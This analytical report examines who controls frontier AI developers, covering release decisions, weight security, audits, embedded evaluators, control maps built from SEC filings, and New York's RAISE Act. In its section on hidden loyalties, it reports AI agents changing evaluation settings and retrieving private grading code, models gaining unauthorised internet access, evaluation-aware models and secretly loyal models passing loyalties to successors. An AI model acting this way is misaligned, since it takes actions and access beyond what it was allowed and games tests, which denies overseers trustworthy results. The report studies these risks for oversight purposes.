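Anthropic staff draft a Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" about development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these reports give the company's reasons for going ahead as well as its test results, which would help anyone trying to reconstruct a decision.

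If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This gives the trustees a direct veto, whereas they otherwise have to act through the directors they elect. But the Responsible Scaling Officer makes "judgment calls" about how to interpret the policy, presumably including whether the argument about competitors mattered enough to require the trust's approval. The board can also rewrite the policy without the trustees' consent, as long as it consults them first. However, the trust elects most of the directors, so those who ignored the trustees' strong objections might lose their seats.

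Anthropic doesn't always say publicly who made a judgement. In February 2026 it announced "our determination" that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it didn't say who had determined this. It did admit that ruling the threshold out required more subjective assessments than it would like.

A company can also start using a model internally long before releasing it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with every model. If it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise at this stage, because a misaligned model could sabotage the training of its successor. The decision to let staff and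 AI agents start using a new model therefore matters almost as much as the decision to release it publicly.

### Copies of the weights

OpenAI protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by more than one person, and detailed logs. In October 2024 Anthropic described similar plans. An employee who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware device, and get a colleague's approval for access that would expire. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to detect intruders. It called these descriptions non-binding. In August 2026 it was still reducing the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems.

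These controls are weakest against the insiders who know them best. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its main security standard had to withstand. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, the whole industry adopt controls that bind even chief executives and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

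A developer's access rules also have limited force on machines that someone else runs. Neither company publishes a list of where its weights are, but the contracts and disputes already described point to four main places:

| Location | What the holder may do | What the holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters the developer owns or rents | The developer's staff may train, test and run the model | An insider could copy the files. The owner of a rented site could cut the power and might gain physical access to the machines |
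| Cloud platforms that sell the model | Run it for customers | Cut it off, or perhaps copy it, depending on the technical safeguards |
| A licensed partner, such as Microsoft | Use the technology within its licence | Go on running models it already holds after a dispute |
| Government systems | Use the model as the contract allows | Break the contract's limits without the developer seeing |

Encryption protects weights better against someone who steals a disk than against whoever administers the machine running the model. OpenAI's framework commits the company to encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally needs to decrypt them to run the model. Some newer chips can protect data even during use, so a developer that required them could let a partner run a model with much less risk of the weights being copied.

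Government systems are particularly hard to check. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* referred to reports that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. Such engineers may see how an agency uses a model, but secrecy rules presumably limit what they can tell their employer.

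### An audit of decisions

An outside examiner could compare these procedures with what people actually did. Brundage (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with 47 co-authors, wants auditors to have deep access to non-public information and to examine how a company makes safety decisions, as well as its products. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which run from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks that could withstand deception, and recommends the lowest as a baseline for frontier AI. According to The Decoder, that level roughly matches the limited outside testing that developers already allow. An audit of who controls the three decisions would need to go further, in six steps:

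1. *Choose the cases.* A developer makes few major releases and large training runs in a year, so the examiner could study all the recent ones. Requests for access to weights may number in the thousands, and a random sample would do. If 10% of requests had skipped approval, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% had, the examiner would need 299. Sampling would probably miss a single theft, so software should also search the complete logs.

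2. *Reconstruct each decision from minutes and messages.* The examiner would write a timeline showing who proposed the decision, who objected, what the approver knew, and when the engineers acted. An approval dated after the model went live would be a formality. Competition officials did similar work when they traced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The law firm WilmerHale also reviewed more than 30,000 documents about Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's board, though the company published only a summary. No public report reconstructs a model release in this way.

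3. *Compare the timeline with written policy.* Anthropic did some of this itself in 2024. It reported that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It now commits to commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year. That review covers procedure, not whether the decisions were good, and the policy doesn't promise to publish it.

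4. *Check permissions against access logs.* The permissions show which accounts could copy the weights, and the logs show which ones did. This is the step closest to routine practice. OpenAI undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit usually tests the controls that the company describes, so it may not reveal an account that everyone has forgotten.

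5. *Interview people who were overruled.* Minutes often leave out how strongly someone objected, and a person who expected to lose may not have objected at all. The examiner could start with members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group whose advice the leadership rejected, or with Anthropic employees who reported breaches of policy. Anthropic gives its board a summary of such reports every quarter. No evaluator has publicly described a systematic set of interviews of this kind.

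6. *Rehearse an emergency stop.* The examiner would arrange a drill without warning the staff, time how long it took them to halt a run or withdraw a model, and check whether the order reached partner clouds. OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in April 2025 because it preferred to attack and assess its own safeguards continuously. That tests whether the safeguards work, but not whether the right people answer the phone.

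The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June, partly tested an emergency stop. They showed that these companies can stop when their leaders choose to. A drill in which the board wants to stop but the chief executive does not would reveal more, since engineers who had never taken an instruction from a director would have to decide whom to obey.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits of AI safety, arguing that companies rarely make standardised, externally verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI and that the science behind such claims is immature. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but it matters much less for auditing decisions, because an examiner can check whether the right person approved a release before it went live without determining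 how dangerous the model was.

### Evaluators inside the company

Some evaluators already have much of the access that such an audit would need. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators permanently. They would have the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

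By mid-October, Anthropic had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, equipment and workspace in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to employees.

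METR published two reports on November 5. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from both reports, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that estimate.

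This is less freedom than Amodei's announcement suggested. Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for research results. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic would have a weaker case for redacting an audit of decisions, because a rival could learn little about building models from the date someone approved a release.

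*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, they are too close socially to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed such social ties. Anthropic's policy bars family members, romantic partners and housemates of its staff from reviewing its Risk Reports, but it doesn't exclude other friends.

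METR's record partly answers the doubts about its independence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the report for February 2026, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because evaluators can publish criticism but can't block a release or dismiss the person who approved it. METR also published its view of the July models almost four months later, too late to affect decisions about them that summer.

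An evaluator that depends on a developer for income may also soften its findings to keep the contract. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better.

Other developers have given outside evaluators varying degrees of access. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each gave METR access to its most capable internal models. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

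Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect a developer's decisions. An examiner could check whether they do by reading the minutes of the next release meeting. If nobody discussed the evaluators' findings, or if the meeting happened before the findings arrived, the evaluators probably had no influence on the release.

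### Hidden loyalties and AI agents

The people authorised to release a model could approve it honestly without knowing that it secretly serves someone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a person or small group could have an AI system trained to be loyal to them while it appeared to serve its users normally. If developers then used that system to build its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. The paper describes a danger, not a known case, but an audit that checks only who signed off on a release could miss a hidden loyalty.

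Testing the finished model may not reveal the problem, since models can sometimes detect an evaluation. The examiner would also need to know who could alter the training data or process without review. Anthropic wants to search its planned logs for training that departs from its published constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The search would offer little protection against an insider who could edit the logs.

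AI agents also complicate the audit because they can gain permissions that nobody meant to give them. By OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quoted in November, five of its agents ran commands on the company's research computers on July 19, 2026, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. For a time, the agents had actual control over part of the testing process without any formal control. OpenAI's leaders rely on test results when deciding whether to release a model, so an agent that can alter the tests could affect a release without access to the release system.

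A simple mistake can have a similar effect. In July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after an error in another company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In its May framework, OpenAI had promised to run models in isolated environments with restricted outside connections by default. Two months later, its agents broke out of a test. An examiner should therefore test what an agent can reach rather than rely on a list of what it is supposed to reach.

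The list of who can start a run, release a model or copy its weights should include software accounts as well as people. Each AI agent needs its own identity so that the logs show which agent acted and who gave it the task. If several agents share an engineer's account, the logs will show only the engineer's name.

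## How can an outsider build a map of control from public records?

Outside researchers can't read a developer's access logs or meeting minutes, but they can build a control map, which records who holds which lever over which decision and the evidence for each entry. A lever is a means of affecting someone else's decision, such as a veto, a supply contract or a threat to resign. Most of the evidence comes from documents that companies publish for investors, who care more about financial returns than about who could stop a training run.

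### Six steps

The steps below build a map for one question: who could stop Anthropic's next large training run?

1. *Fix one decision.* Here, stopping a run means preventing it from starting or interrupting it for at least a month. The one-month minimum excludes short interruptions such as OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026.

2. *List every party with a possible lever.* The prospectus identifies the directors, the trust and the founders' company. Announcements help with suppliers. The one that GIC published, for example, lists new capacity from Amazon, from Google and Broadcom, and from SpaceX. The list should include unlikely parties, because a later step can rule them out but won't add anyone who is missing.

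3. *Record each lever, its trigger and its speed.* The trigger is whatever allows the party to use the lever, and the speed is how soon the run would stop. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, works out that SpaceX's capacity could be gone by early April 2027 under one agreement and the end of May under the other, if either side gives its 90 days' notice as soon as it can. Anthropic can leave its contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft only after a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix, as Zinner reports. The suppliers' own rights to leave may differ, so that entry should stay blank until someone finds the clause.

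4. *Grade the evidence.* From strongest to weakest, the grades are filed contract, sworn testimony, company statement, press report and inference. In September an article on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), described the 90-day clause as Anthropic's right to leave. SpaceX's prospectus had already shown that SpaceX could use it too. A map based on the article alone would have left out SpaceX's strongest lever.

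5. *Test the map by removing one party at a time.* For each party, ask whether the run could continue without it, who would inherit its lever, and who could still stop the run.

6. *Date the map and choose events that force an update.* The most that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX was $84.5 billion in the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, and $120.5 billion in the version that Anthropic published less than a month later.

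The grades describe how well the evidence shows that a lever exists. Whether the lever would work is nearly always an inference. The ranking also suits questions about rights better than questions about conduct. For example, a contract is the best evidence that a partner has the right to withhold consent, but sworn testimony is better evidence that the partner has done so.

An entry can move up the ranking when a primary document becomes public. On October 1, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026) repeated a Reuters report about a document that was not yet public. On October 26, Anthropic filed the contract itself, which had the same $42 billion limit.

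### Who could stop Anthropic's next large run?

This map is dated December 5, 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic completed its share sale.

| Party | Lever | Trigger | Speed | Evidence for the lever | Would it stop the run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Orders a stop | His own judgement | Hours | Company statement | Yes |
| Board | Instructs or dismisses the chief executive | Majority vote | Days | Filed charter | Probably, if staff obey |
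| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Replaces the directors it elects | Trustees' decision | Weeks | Filed charter | Only through the board |
| Technical staff | Refuse to work or resign together | A shared demand | Days | Inference from OpenAI in 2023 | Yes, if enough take part |
| Amazon or Google | Locks Anthropic out | Willingness to break the contract | Minutes | Inference | Yes, if the run uses its machines |
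| Amazon or Google | Delivers chips late | Shortage, or a choice to serve others first | Months | Company statement | It could delay the start |
| SpaceX | Gives 90 days' notice | Free choice from January or March 2027 | April or May 2027 | Prospectus | Perhaps |
| Broadcom | Demands the remaining rent | Default by Anthropic | Unclear | Filed contract | Only in a financial crisis |
| US government | Restricts access to the model | An official finding of danger | Hours | Press reports of the June order | Uncertain |

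The removal test gives very different results for Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on Google's and Nvidia's. A training run on Trainium would stop at once if Amazon disappeared, but it could continue without SpaceX, although Anthropic might have to move some of its remaining chips from training to serving customers. The public record doesn't show where the next run will take place, and that missing fact would improve the map more than any other.

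Removing the chief executive changes little, because his successor could give the same order. Without the US government, only the board, the staff and the companies that run the machines could stop a frontier training run within days against the chief executive's wishes. None of them is publicly known to have done so.

The government's power over development is uncertain because the June export order concerned the use of finished models. However, *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from that month, notes that the order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using them. A similar order covering a model still in training could exclude part of the team building it.

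*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* says the order came after Amazon's chief executive took a report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, to the White House. Amazon was one of at least six companies that alerted senior officials within a day. If this account is right, Amazon helped to get two of Anthropic's models withdrawn without using its shares or contracts. The map should therefore include Amazon's access to officials, which filings don't show, as a further lever, with the evidence graded as a press report.

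The essay also examines whether Anthropic's scaling policy, customers, compute partners, public shareholders or trust could hold back the company's next model, and concludes that none of them is set up to do it. Its test is stricter than the one used here, because it counts only a stop that comes before release and follows a rule the company accepted in advance. That is the better test for a regulator who needs a reliable brake. But it leaves out people who could stop a run for selfish or unpredictable reasons, and a control map has to include them.

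SpaceX might use its right to cancel Anthropic's compute contract to get more money. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that if data-centre capacity became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the contract and charge Anthropic two or three times as much for a new one. As 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports, Elon Musk replied that the clause works in both directions, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful. A cancellation may therefore be most likely to raise Anthropic's bill without harming the training run.

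A map for a run in 2028 would need to include more parties, such as banks and planning authorities, which could matter as much as some of the companies in the table. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still fall through, because someone can terminate them or because a partner must first obtain financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027.

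Several events should force an update:

- SpaceX's notice periods open in January and March 2027.
- A trustee or director leaves.
- Anthropic announces where it will train its next model.
- Anthropic publishes its first annual report as a listed company, in which the auditor must identify the matters it found hardest to check. Cape Fear Advisors points out that a prospectus doesn't have to include this.

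Listed US companies must also report major events, such as a director's resignation, within four business days, so a researcher can set an alert for Anthropic's filings. The public record can change substantially in a few weeks. On October 7, loops could only infer that any power to dissolve the trust without its consent lay in an unpublished agreement. By October 26, Anthropic had filed the trust agreement, so that inference is no longer needed.

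### Eighteen ties

The best recent example of tracing a developer's ties comes from Cape Fear Advisors. In November 2026 it compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with everything that the company's suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that year. It counted each relationship separately, so Google's shares and Google's cloud contract were two ties. It found 18 in all:

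| Who names the other party in its filings | Ties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither | 2 | CoreWeave |

Anyone who had read only Anthropic's prospectus would have missed six of the 18, including an $11.6 billion contract with Akamai.

These counts depend on the study's rules. Nvidia named Anthropic in a filing from November 2025, so if the study had started two months earlier, it would have found five ties named by both sides and seven named only by Anthropic. A tie counted as "neither" can still be public. CoreWeave, a cloud company, announced its deal with Anthropic in a press release.

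The overlap between the ties Anthropic named and the ties its partners named gives a rough estimate of how many are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two separate catches. Partners named eight ties, and Anthropic named half of those. Anthropic also named eight ties that partners did not. If those eight are also half of the ties that partners left out, there are another eight that neither side named. Cape Fear Advisors found two of these, so about six would remain. The numbers are small, and the calculation assumes that each side decides independently what to name, so the true figure could easily be zero or a dozen.

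### Why companies leave out names

A listed company must disclose what a reasonable investor would think important, and the same contract can matter much more to one side than to the other. Akamai's contract with Anthropic is worth 39% of Akamai's revenue a year, and Akamai told investors that the agreement was "no longer immaterial". Google's much larger contract is worth about 4% of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which referred to Anthropic only as "a private company". Microsoft, whose contract is worth about 2% of its revenue, did not name Anthropic either.

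Amazon is an exception to this pattern. Its contract is worth only 1.5% of its revenue, but it names Anthropic, perhaps because it has invested so much in the company. Cape Fear Advisors could compare only seven supply contracts, and none was worth between 4.1% and 39% of the supplier's revenue. The share of revenue at which suppliers start to name Anthropic could be anywhere in that range.

Filings are a biased source for studying control. Suppliers name Anthropic when they depend heavily on it, so those that could cut it off with the least harm to themselves are less likely to mention it. Counting mentions would make Akamai look more important than Google.

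Accounting rules also let a US company leave a customer unnamed, even when it must report that the customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue. SpaceX therefore reports on "Customer B", and Broadcom's latest quarterly report refers to "our customer". Among the four ties that both sides have named, Amazon is the only partner that named Anthropic in its latest regular report.

Press releases sometimes name customers that filings leave anonymous. Broadcom called Anthropic "a customer" in a filing about a guarantee for its chip financing, but named it in the press release about the same deal. Matching figures can also help identify a customer, as with Anthropic's spending on short-term compute and SpaceX's revenue from Customer B, but on their own they support only an inference. Cape Fear Advisors would not identify the customer from that match and relied on Bloomberg for the name.

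Another gap comes from the rules on related parties. A prospectus must have a section on the company's dealings with insiders and large owners that could involve a conflict of interest, but Anthropic's defines large owners by the voting stock they hold. Amazon and Google own large stakes that carry no general vote, so that section doesn't cover their dealings with Anthropic. A reader has to look for those dealings among the risks, the contracts and the notes to the accounts.

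Two parties may both disclose a tie but describe it differently. On September 30, Amazon valued its Anthropic loan notes at $146.2 billion, and Anthropic valued them at $130.5 billion. Both figures are estimates of fair value, so some difference is normal, but the size of this one is unexplained. Such a gap matters little for control, but it is a good reason to record whose figure the map uses.

### Blacked-out contracts

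Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its October prospectus, including contracts with Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Rijo found that large parts of the commercial agreements were redacted. Each gap has three asterisks in square brackets and a citation to Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, which lets a company omit immaterial information that it treats as private or confidential. Since 2019 companies have not needed advance permission, though SEC staff can ask for the full text.

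The redactions in Anthropic's contracts cover prices for groups of chips, several prices at which loans convert into shares, and the targets that release Google's and Amazon's funding. A researcher can still use the rest to map control by recording Google's right to defer money and the kind of target that triggers it, and leaving the target's level blank.

The exhibits can also correct a simplified account of a contract. Amazon's stake in Anthropic seems to exceed its agreed cap, but Zinner reports that Amazon and Google can each waive their own cap. That may explain the difference, and it would mean the caps do little to protect Anthropic.

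Some contracts are not filed at all, because a company must file only material contracts outside its ordinary business, with some exceptions. In May 2026 the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreement with Anthropic. SpaceX argued that it didn't have to, partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's October filing, which Cape Fear Advisors compared with SpaceX's, showed longer terms that weakened this argument. An outsider who relied only on SpaceX's account would have had an out-of-date entry in the map for the supplier that could leave soonest.

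### Chains of shareholding

A holding company may own a second company that owns a third, so the owner at the top can be hard to see. Network measures of ownership trace these chains by computer. The best-known study, *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011), started with 43,060 multinational companies in a 2007 database and followed every chain of shareholding it could find. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders joined by a million ownership ties.

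Their basic rule is that anyone with more than half of a company's shares controls all of it. Suppose Ada owns 60% of Birch, and Birch owns 60% of Cedar. Ada is entitled to only 36% of Cedar's profits (60% of 60%). But she controls Birch, which controls Cedar, so the rule gives her full control of both. If Birch has revenue of $10 billion and Cedar $5 billion, Ada's share of that revenue is $7.8 billion, but her *network control* is $15 billion. In general:

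*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *C*ᵢⱼ (*v*ⱼ + *c*ⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢ is the network control of shareholder *i*, *C*ᵢⱼ is the control that *i* has over company *j* (1 for full control, 0 for none), and *v*ⱼ is the company's revenue. The last term, *c*ⱼ, passes control up the chain by adding whatever company *j* controls. If companies own shares in one another, the chain becomes a loop and the formula can count the same revenue repeatedly. The study corrected for this and tested rules that leave minority shareholders with some control.

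Vitali and colleagues found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the revenue of all the multinationals. A group of 147 companies, tightly linked by shareholdings in one another, held nearly 40%. Three-quarters of the companies in the densely connected core were financial firms.

One objection is that a fund may hold shares for its clients without wanting to direct the business. An index fund buys a company because it is in the index, and it usually owns the company's competitors too. The authors replied that large holders could at least exert control, through votes or private conversations, and that some evidence suggests financial firms do so. They also acknowledged that no study had shown whether the core ever acted as a bloc. Their figures are therefore best read as a measure of who could have influence, which is close to the UK's test for material influence, and they don't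 show who gave an order.

The method would work badly on Anthropic. If it followed shares of ownership, Amazon and Google would rank near the top, while the founders' company and the trust, which hold one special share each, would hardly appear. If it followed votes instead, the founders would rank first and Amazon would hardly appear, although Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's chips. The method is better suited to xAI, where the chain of ownership runs through shares in SpaceX, and it could help find one investor behind several developers.

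### What each kind of record can reveal

| Record | What it can reveal | What it usually cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Contracts, voting rights, large payments | Informal pressure, redacted terms |
| Court discovery | Private messages, sworn accounts of motives | Matters outside the dispute |
| Leaks | What a company wanted to keep private | What the leaker held back |
| Job postings | New sites, chips and teams | Who gives the orders, or whether the company hired anyone |
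| Corporate registers | Directors and registered owners | Supply contracts, and often the beneficial owner |

Court discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, is the best source on motives. The emails in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon and the testimony in *Musk v. OpenAI* showed what people wrote and said before they expected outsiders to read it. But someone has to sue first, and lawyers choose the passages that help their side. A company that settles its disputes quietly will leave a much smaller public record than one that fights them in court, even if its leaders behave no better.

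Leaks can reveal information that no filing covers. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. They showed that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, the direct cost of providing its services, went to Microsoft, which was also one of its largest investors. A leaked document without such verification should get a lower grade, because a forger or a disgruntled employee could have altered it.

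A single job posting is weak evidence. If a developer advertises for many engineers who can program Trainium chips, it probably plans to use Amazon's machines heavily, but it may never fill those jobs. A researcher can still use the postings' dates and locations to work out where to look for a lease or a building permit.

Registers often identify a company's direct owners reliably but not its beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately benefits from or directs the investment, and may be several companies removed from the owner listed. For example, one investment fund reported $134 million of exposure to Anthropic through a company called Magnitude ANC III. A list of Anthropic's stockholders might show a company like that but not the investors behind it. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not publish stockholder lists.

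### Private and Chinese developers

A private developer's partners may have to publish information that the developer keeps private. Between January 1 and July 17, 2026, before Anthropic had made any public filing, 999 SEC filings named the company. Cape Fear Advisors found that most were routine reports from investment funds, which reveal little about control. In other, much more useful filings, the data-centre company TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, and SpaceX disclosed the 90-day clause.

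The same approach works for OpenAI, since Microsoft reports on it to investors and the UK's competition authority has published a long decision about their partnership. It works less well for Google DeepMind, which gets its money and computing power from its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet has no need to describe that internal arrangement publicly, so a map of DeepMind would depend more on testimony, leaks and former employees.

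The best starting point for researching Chinese developers is China's public corporate register, which lists the shareholders and senior officers of domestic companies. Reuters used Chinese corporate records to find the state's 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary. Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, have published prospectuses, and Alibaba files annual reports in the United States.

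Chinese registers can also mislead. China bars foreign investors from owning certain internet businesses, so the parent company often controls them through contracts. A few Chinese citizens appear on the register as the owners, but they have signed over the profits and their votes. A map built from the register alone would put these people at the top, even though the contracts, such as those Alibaba describes in its US filings, leave them little power of their own.

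The state's means of control are harder to document. Private companies rarely publish what their Party committees discuss, and an official's request may never be written down. A researcher could identify DeepSeek's legal owners from the register, but would have to rely on press reports for the travel limits on its staff and the pressure to use Huawei's chips. Both belong on the map, with a low grade, because leaving them out would make the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, look freer than he probably is.

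A map of a Chinese developer will usually be shorter than one of Anthropic because fewer records are public. It should mark which records the researcher searched without finding anything, and which she could not search. Otherwise a reader might compare the two maps and conclude that fewer people have power over the Chinese company.

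## What must developers disclose to regulators, and what does it leave out?

Outside researchers have to work out who controls a developer from documents that companies write for investors, but a regulator can order the developer to supply the information. New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will require developers to do so from January 1, 2027. But it requires much less from listed companies than from private ones, and Anthropic's filing could leave out nearly everyone with power over the company.

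### New York's list of owners

Under section 1428, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses and three people whom officials can contact. It also lists owners, under one of two rules:

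- If the developer or its ultimate parent is private, it must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer, and everyone who did so in the previous five years.
- If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only those who own 50% or more.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the reported information changes materially.

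Anthropic moved from the first rule to the second when its shares began trading on November 19, 2026. New York had opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If Anthropic had registered between those dates, it would have done so as a private company and presumably listed Google and Amazon.

Amazon's place on that list would have depended on how officials treated loans that convert into shares. At the end of September, these loans made up about three-fifths of the value of Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Without them, its stake may have been only a little above 5%.

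The list of past owners would have included the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which held about 8% of Anthropic until its administrators sold the stake in 2024. None of the seven co-founders owns 5% or more, but the law's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and together the seven own roughly a tenth of the company.

Now that Anthropic is listed, the look-back no longer applies, and Amazon and Google are far below the 50% threshold. New York may have required less of listed companies because federal rules already make large holders of their voting stock identify themselves. But those rules don't cover Amazon's and Google's Anthropic shares, which carry no general vote.

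OpenAI is still private, so its statement should be more informative, but it could also mislead. Microsoft's stake was slightly larger than the OpenAI Foundation's at the 2025 restructuring, so a reader who saw only the stakes might think Microsoft has more power, even though the Foundation appoints every OpenAI director.

A developer that files nothing, or doesn't correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than $2,000 a second. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and up to $3 million for each later one, which may be the real deterrent. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), interprets those penalties as covering failure to file a disclosure statement. But the Act applies them to documents that a developer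 must "publish or transmit", and a developer could argue that filing a statement is neither.

The public may not see the owners' names. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but section 1428 doesn't specify whether the list includes what they reported. The full text of the law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts incident reports and risk assessments from public-records requests but doesn't mention disclosure statements, so a journalist could request a statement, though the developer might object that it contains trade secrets.

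### Is a vote an "interest"?

Anthropic's Class F share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the general vote but no claim on profits. Whether Anthropic has to report it depends on what "a fifty percent or greater interest" means, and the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), which reproduces the Act's defined terms, has no entry for "interest" or "beneficially own". Three readings give three different lists:

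| If "interest" means | Anthropic must now list | It would list at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the stock | Nobody | Amazon and Google, and perhaps the founders as a group |
| A share of the general vote | The founders' company | The founders' company, and anyone with about a tenth of Class A |
| The power to choose directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trust and the founders' company |

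The first reading is closest to ordinary speech, since people who "own an interest" in a business usually have a claim on its money. The Act also uses "controlling" elsewhere, so lawmakers could have used it here if they had meant votes.

Federal securities rules support the second reading because they treat anyone who has or shares the power to vote a stock as its beneficial owner. Under those rules, the founders' company beneficially owns the Class F share, whatever it is worth. The rules don't settle whether a single share amounts to half of Anthropic. But if only economic stakes count, the 50% rule will hardly ever reveal an owner's name except when one company owns another. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has about 60% of Meta's votes but far less than half of its stock.

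The second reading is probably better, though a court could disagree. A cautious company would list the founders' company and explain why. The statement still might not name the founders, because securities lawyers generally don't treat any one person as the owner of votes that three or more people direct by majority. The seven decide by majority how to vote the Class F share.

The choice also affects what New York learns later. If the founders' share lapsed because too few of them remained at Anthropic, the public shareholders would control the general vote. On the voting reading, that would be a material change, and Anthropic would have to file again. On the economic reading, the statement would list no owners before or after the change.

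The state office that runs the registry could end the uncertainty with a one-sentence definition. It would not need new legislation, because the Act lets it make rules to carry out the law.

### Who falls between "developer" and "affiliate"?

New York defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A frontier developer counts as *large*, and must file a disclosure statement, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller.

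AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of California's law, has the same definitions. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version of SB 315 that the state senate passed. None of the three defines "control", so officials would have to choose among tests like those in merger law, accounting and banking.

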